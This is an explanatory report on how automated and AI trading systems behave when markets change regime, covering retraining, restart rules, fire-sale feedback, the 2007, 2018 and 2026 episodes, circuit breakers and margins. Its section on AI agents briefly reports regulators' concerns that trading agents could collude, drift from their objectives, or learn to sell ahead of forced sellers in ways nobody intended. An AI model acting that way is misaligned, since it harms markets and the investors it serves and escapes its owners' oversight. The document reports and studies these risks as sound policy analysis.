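Recent evidence partly supports both updating often and retraining cautiously. The 2026 calibration study of 14 forecasting models suggests that corrections become outdated, while *What Changed?* shows that alarms can prompt needless retraining. Neither study compared retraining schedules during a market crisis, so they don't show which interval is best.

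The best results for models that adapt while in use also concern scale, as with the volatility-control fund that used feedback to stay near its target. Al Ridhawi and colleagues' forecasting system adjusts its own settings, but it did this least well in volatile markets.

Frequent updates also make testing harder. ESMA lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes after which firms should consider retesting, and warns that small recalibrations can add up to a large untested change. Suppose a firm retests only when an update changes position sizes by more than 10%. Twelve monthly increases of 5% would never trigger a test, but together they would raise positions by 80%. The firm can avoid this by comparing each update with the last fully tested version instead of last month's.

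A firm could test a range of volatility settings in advance and let staff adjust them within that range during a crisis. A change to how the model predicts direction is closer to a new model and should go through the full tests, since a few weeks of crisis data can't justify it.

### When to restart

As with staged cuts, the threshold for restarting should be lower than the one for stopping, or noise can switch the system on and off repeatedly. Suppose a fund stops when estimated volatility rises above 1.5%, using the weighted estimate with a decay of 0.94. During a long turbulent spell, the estimate will fall below 1.5% by chance on about 2% of days, but below 1.25% on only about 0.1%. A fund that waits for 1.25% will therefore rarely restart too early, but it will wait longer after volatility returns to 1%, because the estimate takes about 27 days to fall to 1.25%, compared with 14 to fall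 to 1.5%. At 0.04% a day, the extra 13 days cost a fully invested fund about 0.5% of its capital.

#### Shadow running

Before restarting a system, its owner can run it on live data without acting on its decisions, which engineers call shadow running. This can reveal broken inputs, excessive trading and badly scaled risk estimates. Profit is a poor test because a sound strategy that earns an average of 0.04% a day has a 57% chance of making money over 20 calm days, compared with 50% for a useless one.

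Testing the scale works much better. Suppose the owner refuses to restart the system if losses exceed its 5% VaR on at least four days out of 20. A correctly scaled system fails this test 1.6% of the time. If the market is turbulent and the VaR is still set for a calm market, the system fails about 60% of the time.

Running a system in shadow mode doesn't show how its trades would move prices or whether other traders would accept its offers, so a small live trial should follow. The FCA found that firms start new algorithms with small pilot trades, which staff examine closely, and then expand in phases. The same procedure suits a restart. A lender's trial also has to last long enough for the first payments to come due.

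#### The cost of staying out

A stop with no review date can last too long, because a stopped system makes no losses that anyone could be blamed for. A fund that expects to earn 0.04% a day gives up a return of about 10% if it stays out of the market for a year. A short stop can also be expensive. A fund that sold its US shares at the close on 8 April 2025 and bought them back a day later ended up almost 9% behind one that kept them.

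### A timeline for the example market

Suppose a fund trades the example market with a strategy that earns 0.04% a day in calm. It targets a volatility of 1% a day, and its owner stops the strategy whenever a CUSUM test signals turbulence. Turbulence begins on day 1 and lasts 50 days, the average length. The detection delays and early cuts in exposure are the averages calculated in earlier sections.

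| End of day | What happens | Exposure for the next day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Volatility has doubled, but the fund held its full position all day | Nearly 100% |
| 5 | Volatility targeting has reduced the position | 75% |
| 10 | The alarm sounds, and the owner stops the strategy and sells | 0% |
| 20 | The developer resets the volatility estimate to about 2%, adjusts the limits and starts a shadow run | 0% |
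| 40 | The shadow run passes its test of scale, and a live trial starts at a quarter of the target exposure | 13% |
| 50 | The trial goes to half of the target, and turbulence ends, though nobody knows this yet | 25% |
| 60 | The fund returns to its whole target exposure | 62% |
| 75 | A second detector signals calm, and the developer resets the volatility estimate to about 1% | 100% |

The target exposure is 50% while estimated volatility is 2%, so the fund holds 13% on day 41 and 25% on day 51. By day 60 the estimate has started to fall, which raises the target to 62%.

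The fund restarts without waiting for calm because, once the developer has corrected the scale, it can trade in turbulence with smaller positions. Waiting for the second detector would have kept it out for another 35 days. If the turbulence lasted 100 days instead of 50, the fund would still restart on day 40, but it would stay near half exposure until the turbulence ended, then return gradually to full exposure by about day 125. If the turbulence ended just as the alarm sounded, the fund would stay out of the market for a month of calm with no benefit.

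Compared with volatility targeting alone, this plan gives up the equivalent of about 23 days at full exposure. If the strategy still earns 0.04% a day, the stop costs the fund about 0.9% of its capital before trading costs. If the strategy has instead begun to lose 0.1% a day, the stop saves about 2.3%. On these figures, the stop is worth its expected cost if the owner puts the chance of such a failure above 29%. An owner who thinks failure is less likely could leave out the stop and rely on volatility targeting, unless the fund can't afford the larger loss.

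## What happens when many systems react at once

The fund in this timeline sells everything on day 10, and the figures assume that its sales don't affect the price, which is reasonable for one small fund. But if hundreds of funds follow similar plans, they try to sell in the same few days and push the price down. The lower price then triggers more sales, so a rule that protects one fund can increase the losses of all of them.

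### The feedback formula

Suppose a 1% fall in the market makes automated systems sell enough shares to lower the price by a further k%. If each later fall triggers sales in the same proportion, the next one is k × k%, and so on:

total fall = 1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k) per cent

If k is 0.5, the falls are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, which add up to 2%. If k is 0.8, they add up to 5%. If k is 1 or more, each fall is at least as large as the one before, and prices keep falling until something else stops them, such as buyers who think the shares have become cheap.

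Leverage is one source of this feedback. Take a fund that owns $100 million of shares and has $25 million of capital, a leverage of 4. A 1% fall leaves it with $99 million of shares and $24 million of capital. To return to a leverage of 4, it can hold only $96 million of shares, so it sells $3 million. In general, a fund that keeps its leverage at L sells (L − 1)% of its holdings after a 1% fall, and a fund without debt sells nothing. If all the selling comes from such funds,

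k = share of the market they own × (L − 1) × price impact

Price impact here is the percentage by which the price falls when funds sell 1% of all the shares in the market. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Share of market owned | Leverage | Price impact | k | Total fall after a 1% shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.25% |
| 10% | 4 | 2 | 0.6 | 2.5% |
| 13% | 4 | 2 | 0.78 | 4.5% |
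| 10% | 4 | 3 | 0.9 | 10% |

The first column rises when more firms use similar models, and the price impact rises when trading is thin. Because the formula divides by 1 − k, a small change in k has a much larger effect when k is already high.

Funds that keep their leverage constant also buy after prices rise, so the feedback enlarges moves in both directions. If k rises from 0.2 to 0.6, every move doubles in size. That would raise the example market's volatility from its calm level of 1% to its turbulent level of 2% without any change in the news. Funds that target volatility would then cut their positions, adding to the selling.

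Shared loss limits make the danger hard to detect in advance. Suppose funds with a leverage of 5 together own 2% of the market, and each sells everything once it has lost 5% of its capital. A 0.9% fall in the price triggers no sales, but a 1% fall brings all the funds to their limit, and with a price impact of 2, their sales lower the price by another 4%. An estimate of k based on smaller falls would be zero.

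Prices show only the total fall, so nobody can observe the feedback, k, directly. Researchers have to infer it from episodes in which many funds probably sold for the same reason.

### August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, many funds that used computer models to pick US shares lost large amounts of money. These funds bet on some shares and against others, so a fall in the whole market should not have hurt them much. Khandani and Lo (2007) could not see the funds' holdings, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* they simulated a simple strategy of the same general type. Each day, the strategy buys shares that did worse than average the day before and bets against those that did better. The table compares a leveraged version of this strategy with the S&P 500.

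| | 7 August | 8 August | 9 August | 10 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated strategy | −4.6% | −11.3% | −11.4% | +23.7% |
| S&P 500 | +0.6% | +1.4% | −3.0% | 0.0% |

A fund with these returns would have lost about 7% if it had stayed invested for all four days, but 25% if it had sold everything at the close on 9 August.

Khandani and Lo suggest, in what is known as the unwinding hypothesis, that at least one large fund sold its positions quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage debt. The sales moved prices against other funds with similar positions, which then had to cut their own. The rebound on 10 August supports this explanation, because prices tend to recover when forced selling ends, whereas bad news about the companies would probably have had a lasting effect.

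Khandani and Lo calculated the simulated losses from real prices, but they inferred the forced sale. In a later paper, they used records of individual trades to simulate a market-making strategy, which lost money that week but made money before and afterwards. They concluded that some market makers had probably withdrawn from the market starting on 8 August, which would have made every sale move prices more.

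Leverage had also increased before the crisis. The simulated strategy's average daily return without leverage fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007 as competition grew. Funds that wanted to keep their old returns had to borrow more, which made them more vulnerable to one another's sales.

### February 2018

The feedback is easier to trace when the trading rule is public. Before February 2018, some investment products promised the opposite of the daily change in VIX futures, which are contracts on the future level of the VIX, and others promised twice the daily change. To keep these promises, the companies running them had to adjust their positions at the end of each day.

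Suppose an inverse product has $1 billion of assets and a $1 billion bet against the futures. If the futures rise by 10%, it loses $100 million. It now has $900 million of assets but a bet worth $1.1 billion, so it must buy $200 million of futures to reduce the bet to $900 million. A product of the same size designed to return double the daily change starts with $2 billion of futures. After the same rise, it has $1.2 billion of assets and $2.2 billion of futures. It needs $2.4 billion of futures, so it must also buy $200 million. Both products have to buy after a rise, even though their investors have made opposite bets.

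On 5 February 2018 the S&P 500 fell by 4.1%, and the VIX rose from about 17 to 37, its largest one-day percentage rise at the time. XIV, one of the largest inverse volatility products, lost about 96% of its value. Augustin, Cheng and Van den Bergen (2021), in *Volmageddon and the Failure of Short Volatility Products*, explain the collapse as a feedback loop in which the products had to buy VIX futures to rebalance, and their buying pushed up the prices of those futures.

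The products' terms and size were public, so anyone could calculate roughly how many futures the products had to buy. The effect of those purchases on the futures price is less certain, because other investors were also buying protection against a crash that day. It is even harder to show that the loop made shares fall further. Dealers who sold the futures may have added to the fall by selling shares to protect themselves, but the episode had started with a fall in share prices.

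### June to October 2026

The losses of summer 2026 were smaller. CNA (2026), citing a Goldman Sachs note, reported in July that funds trading by algorithm had earned 14.4% for the year by 22 June but only 10.8% by early July. They lost about 3% in just over two weeks, while stock-picking funds lost 2.2%.

Goldman attributed the algorithmic funds' losses to bets against some of the most crowded parts of the market, including US shares. To close such a bet, a fund has to buy the shares back. If many funds do this at once, they push the price up and increase the losses of funds that still hold the bet. Goldman also reported that stock-pickers had sold AI-related shares so heavily that hedge funds' leverage fell to its lowest level in a year. Crowding is Goldman's explanation for the measured returns and leverage. The large swings in chipmakers' shares could have caused losses even if each fund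 had traded alone.

October was worse. According to the Hindustan Times, JPMorgan Chase found that many hedge funds had their worst month since the start of the Covid pandemic. A Bloomberg index of hedge fund returns fell by only 1.7%, but the main fund of Arini, a credit specialist, lost 19.7%.

The article focuses mostly on multi-strategy funds, which divide their money among many teams of traders. Each team chooses its own trades, and the fund sets limits on the team's losses. Many funds make a team start selling once its losses exceed 5% and may close the team if it loses more than 7.5%. These limits are close together for a team that uses leverage. At a leverage of 5, a 1% move against the team brings it to the first limit. If k is 0.5, the first round of forced sales moves the price by another 0.5%, which brings every team with the same position to the second limit.

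Multi-strategy funds depend on their teams' bets being unrelated, but those bets became more related as AI affected more of the economy. A bet on copper can no longer offset a bet on data-centre companies if both depend on demand for AI.

The Hindustan Times reports that October's market moves forced some of these funds to sell, but it doesn't say how many teams reached a limit or how much their sales moved prices. Investors also had other reasons to sell that month, including worries about French government debt and trouble in credit markets. The limits could plausibly have made October's market moves worse, but nobody has shown by how much.

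### Did funds cause the November falls?

Technology shares fell sharply again on 5 November 2026. The Hindustan Times argues that this time hedge funds were "innocent", because they had already sold so much that they had little left to sell. According to data it cites from the bank UBS, hedge funds sold more on six days of the previous month than on 5 November.

This is reasonable evidence about hedge funds, but other investors also follow automated rules. Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility* reports that funds which cut exposure when volatility rises sold about $400 billion of shares between mid-October and late November, about $14 billion per trading day. Goldman Sachs expected trend-following funds to sell another $68 billion over the next five trading days, at about the same pace. Meanwhile, the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 index was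 moving by 3% to 6% on some days.

Both accounts can be true, because hedge funds may have sold little on 5 November while volatility-control funds sold steadily for weeks. But totals like these are usually estimates of what the funds' rules require, not records of their trades. Even an exact figure for sales would not show how much the sales lowered prices, because someone bought every share the funds sold.

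Official evidence suggests that the feedback was real but limited. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says, based on conversations with market participants, that hedge funds' sales contributed to a rise in the interest rate on French government bonds. It also says that existing weaknesses amplified some market moves, but that little stress spread between markets.

Selling also makes the next shock less dangerous. A fund that has already halved its leverage has fewer shares to sell, so k is lower. This could explain why hedge funds sold less on 5 November. A small response to one shock is therefore weak evidence that the rules will be safe when leverage is high again.

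### AI agents

The systems in these episodes mostly followed simple rules. AI agents, which can plan and carry out a series of actions without a person directing each one, could make more complicated decisions but still all act at the same time.

*Monsters in the deep* (Hall, 2024) sets out this argument in detail. Jonathan Hall is a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system. He expects investors to give more money to whichever type of model performs best, leaving less for the alternatives. People disagree partly because nobody can read everything, and that disagreement helps a market absorb shocks. Models that can all process the same data may disagree less. When more money follows one strategy, its returns fall and its users need more leverage, as happened before August 2007.

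Hall also worries about agents that trade on other investors' behaviour. If such an agent predicts more forced selling, it can profit by selling first, even if the price is already too low. A system trained only to make money could learn to do this without anyone intending it.

He calls the speech a thought experiment and accepts that AI traders might turn out to be as varied as human ones. The Alpha Arena contests lend this some support, since language models with identical instructions traded at very different rates. But models that trade at different rates might still all sell in a crash.

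#### How much trading do agents do?

In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England saw no current systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). On 1 April 2026 the Financial Policy Committee similarly judged that firms had not yet deployed advanced AI, such as agents, in ways that posed systemic risk, but that the danger could rise quickly (CNA, 2026).

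According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026), trading firms used the more autonomous systems mainly for research, writing code and surveillance. One obstacle to wider use was that such systems are hard to test and limit in markets where economic relationships can change quickly. Regime changes have therefore probably slowed the adoption of AI agents in trading.

The Bank's warnings became stronger during 2026. Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, argued at a conference in Portugal on 29 June that AI capabilities were growing faster than before and that central banks should prepare for further surprises (Breeden, 2026). The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* reports her concern that agents could amplify volatility if they responded the same way to the same triggers, especially if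 their objectives had drifted.

In November, Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Hall had also warned that agents might collude and might threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. Later that month, the Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The committee also warned that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each one worked as its owner intended. A kill switch that responds to faults would not react in that case, because the agents would be working correctly.

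Business Quarter also gives results from an October survey of financial firms by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority.

| Type of agent in use | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Supports decisions that people control | 80% |
| Acts within set restrictions | 46% |
| Has conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Has broad autonomy | 2% |

These figures cover all uses of agents, including customer service, so they don't show how many firms let agents trade. A count of firms can also understate the risk, because a few large traders affect prices more than many small ones.

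#### Do AI agents herd?

Herding occurs when traders buy or sell together, either because they copy each other or respond alike to the same information. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues tested two kinds of AI agent in a simulated investment fund. Each agent had to decide whether to withdraw its money, and withdrawals could harm those who stayed.

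Agents that used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method, all withdrew even when the fund's investments were sound. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the hot stove effect, named after a cat that burns itself once and then avoids all stoves, including cold ones. An agent that loses money by staying in the fund soon starts withdrawing instead, so it never learns that staying would usually have been profitable. Language models never withdrew when the investments were sound, but when the investments were mediocre, they failed to coordinate and their withdrawals were hard to predict.

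The experiment suggests that the risk depends on the type of AI, so results for one type may not apply to another. The experiment also involves a single, simple decision, whereas real traders choose among thousands of investments and can learn from other people's crises as well as their own.

Shuchen Meng and Xupeng Chen studied nearly one million holdings of investment funds and found that portfolios became more similar as AI spread through the industry, especially at firms that used it more, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street’s AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading*. This is a correlation, and firms that use more AI may differ in other ways, such as owning more technology shares. In Meng and Chen's model, a profitable signal now loses half its extra return in about 18 months, compared with five to seven years before AI was widespread.

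The same article reports that four AI models in a simulated trading challenge all took too much risk. Their portfolios had volatility of 20% to 40%, while the suitable range for the investor was about 7% to 15%. If AI models commonly take too much risk, they could contribute to feedback even when they disagree about which shares to buy, because oversized positions reach loss limits sooner. The Straits Times notes that none of the studies proves that AI will make markets more fragile, and that crowded trades in technology shares long predate modern AI.

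The Bank is now working on this question with the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers will study how each kind interprets information and responds to constraints, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. They also plan to test amplification under stress and ways to intervene.

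Comparing agents with fixed rules is valuable because volatility-control funds already sell together, and regulators need to know whether agents would make this worse. But the results will depend on the instructions and models the researchers choose, and a simulated market can't show how much real money firms will give to agents. The Bank might also test real firms' responses. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI’s Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that turmoil caused by AI is one option for the Bank's next system-wide exercise, but that it has made no decision.

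### Market-wide circuit breakers

A circuit breaker can interrupt the feedback by halting trading for everyone. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that Breeden and her partners are considering whether markets need such a control for faulty AI models. Stock markets already have circuit breakers, so some evidence exists on how well they work.

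#### The United States in March 2020

In the United States, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close halts trading in all shares for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% causes a second halt, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. These halts give people time to check their systems, arrange cash and decide whether to buy.

The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020, and the index never reached 13%.

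| Date | Fall at the close |
|---|---|
| 9 March | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 5.2% |

The index closed below the 7% threshold on three of the four days, so the halts did not stop the falls. They may have slowed them, but nobody can know what would have happened without a halt. A working group that included the exchanges concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The exchanges were judging their own rules, but their conclusion is consistent with the index staying above the 13% threshold on all four days.

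#### China in January 2016

China introduced a circuit breaker at the start of 2016 and abandoned it after four trading days. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds on 4 January and again on 7 January, each time hitting the second within minutes of trading resuming. On 7 January the market traded for only about 15 minutes in total, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening.

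One flaw in China's trading halts was the small gap between the 5% and 7% thresholds. Suppose daily volatility is 3% and half the trading day remains. By chance alone, an index already down 5% has about a one-in-three chance of reaching a 7% loss, while an index down 7% has less than a one-in-200 chance of reaching a 13% loss. After the first Chinese halt, traders had good reason to expect the second and to sell before they were locked in.

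China's weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders also contributed to the falls. Shares fell again on 11 January, by about 5%, when the circuit breaker no longer applied. The speed of the second falls, after trading reopened, is better evidence against the circuit breaker than the size of the whole decline.

#### How a threshold can raise volatility

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) explains why traders might rush to sell. In its model, two groups of investors disagree about the economy, and the optimists borrow to buy more shares. While the market is open, they can reduce their debt gradually as prices fall. Once a circuit breaker closes the market, they can't sell, and they could lose everything before it reopens.

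The optimists therefore sell before the index reaches the threshold. The pessimists have to buy these shares and will do so only at a lower price. As the index gets closer to the threshold, the same bad news moves prices further, which makes a halt more likely. This is called the magnet effect. In the feedback formula, k rises as the index nears the threshold.

Chen and colleagues report evidence from market data that supports their predictions. March 2020 is a poor test because three of the four halts came within minutes of the opening, leaving little time to observe the market approaching the threshold. In the model, a halt prevents both useful trades and trades based on mistaken beliefs, so investors as a whole may gain or lose. The model therefore doesn't imply that regulators should abolish circuit breakers.

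This argument supports wide gaps between thresholds and short halts in a market with many AI agents. If traders expect to be locked in for only 15 minutes, they have less reason to sell early than if the market might close until the next day. A halt can also move the selling elsewhere, because a fund that needs cash will sell whatever it still can.

### Varied models

If firms used more varied models, fewer of them would sell at the same time. Suppose funds that own 10% of a market have a leverage of 4 and the price impact is 2, so k is 0.6. If half of them switched to a rule that doesn't sell when prices fall, k would drop to 0.3, and the total fall after a 1% shock would shrink from 2.5% to about 1.4%.

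Funds that use completely different forecasts can still sell at the same time if they have the same 5% loss limit, volatility target or lender. Hall recommends that AI traders have built-in loss limits and human oversight, which is sensible for each firm. But if many firms choose the same loss limits, these safeguards become a cause of simultaneous selling.

Technical dependence can have a similar effect. Members of the Bank's AI Consortium, which brings together regulators and industry, noted that speed, autonomy and shared dependencies could make failures occur together even where firms use different models (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). A regulator that counted only the different models in use could therefore underestimate the risk.

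### Slower rules

Spreading sales over a longer period gives buyers more time to arrive. The Bank of England's July report compares two waves of selling in UK government bonds. In autumn 2022, falling bond prices forced leveraged funds that manage pension money to sell, and the Bank had to intervene. In spring 2026, after war in the Middle East pushed up energy prices, hedge funds sold about twice as many bonds as insurers and pension funds had sold before the 2022 intervention, but the market kept working.

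The sales in 2022 happened within a week, while those in 2026 took about a month. Selling was about twice as fast in 2022, or more than three times as fast after adjusting for the bonds' sensitivity to interest rates. In 2026, some hedge funds also bought bonds while others sold. The Bank of England also credits stronger rules for pension-related funds since 2022, so speed was not the only difference. Still, the comparison suggests that the pace of selling can matter more than the amount.

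Each fund gains by selling before the others. If k is 0.8, a fund that sells right after the first fall loses 1%, while one that waits until the end loses 5%. If only one manager adopts a slower rule, it mostly helps faster competitors. Funds will therefore probably sell slowly only if a rule requires all of them to, or if they have so little leverage that nothing forces them to hurry.

### Margin requirements that rise less in stress

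Margin is money a trader must deposit to cover possible losses. Lenders usually ask for more when volatility rises, and so do clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade. This protects them, but it also forces their customers to sell.

A fund with $10 million of capital can hold up to $100 million of shares if its lender requires a margin of 10%. If volatility doubles and the margin rises to 20%, the fund can hold only $50 million and must sell anything above that, even if it hasn't lost any money. The Basel Committee and other international bodies found that clearing houses' requirements for this kind of margin rose by about $300 billion in March 2020.

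One remedy is to require more margin in calm periods. EU rules offer clearing houses several ways to do this, such as giving at least 25% of the weight to data from stressed periods when they calculate margins. In the example, the margin in calm conditions would then be 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 20%, or 12.5%. The fund could hold at most $80 million of shares, so a rise in the margin to 20% would force it to sell $30 million instead of $50 million.

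The drawback is that the fund must hold a fifth less in calm markets. A lender could avoid this by keeping the calm margin at 10% and raising it to only 15% in turbulence. The fund would then have to sell $33 million of assets, but the lender would have less protection if the fund failed, and a failed lender could force many other funds to sell. Higher margins in calm periods seem safer because they limit leverage before a crisis, while funds can still reduce their positions without all selling at once.
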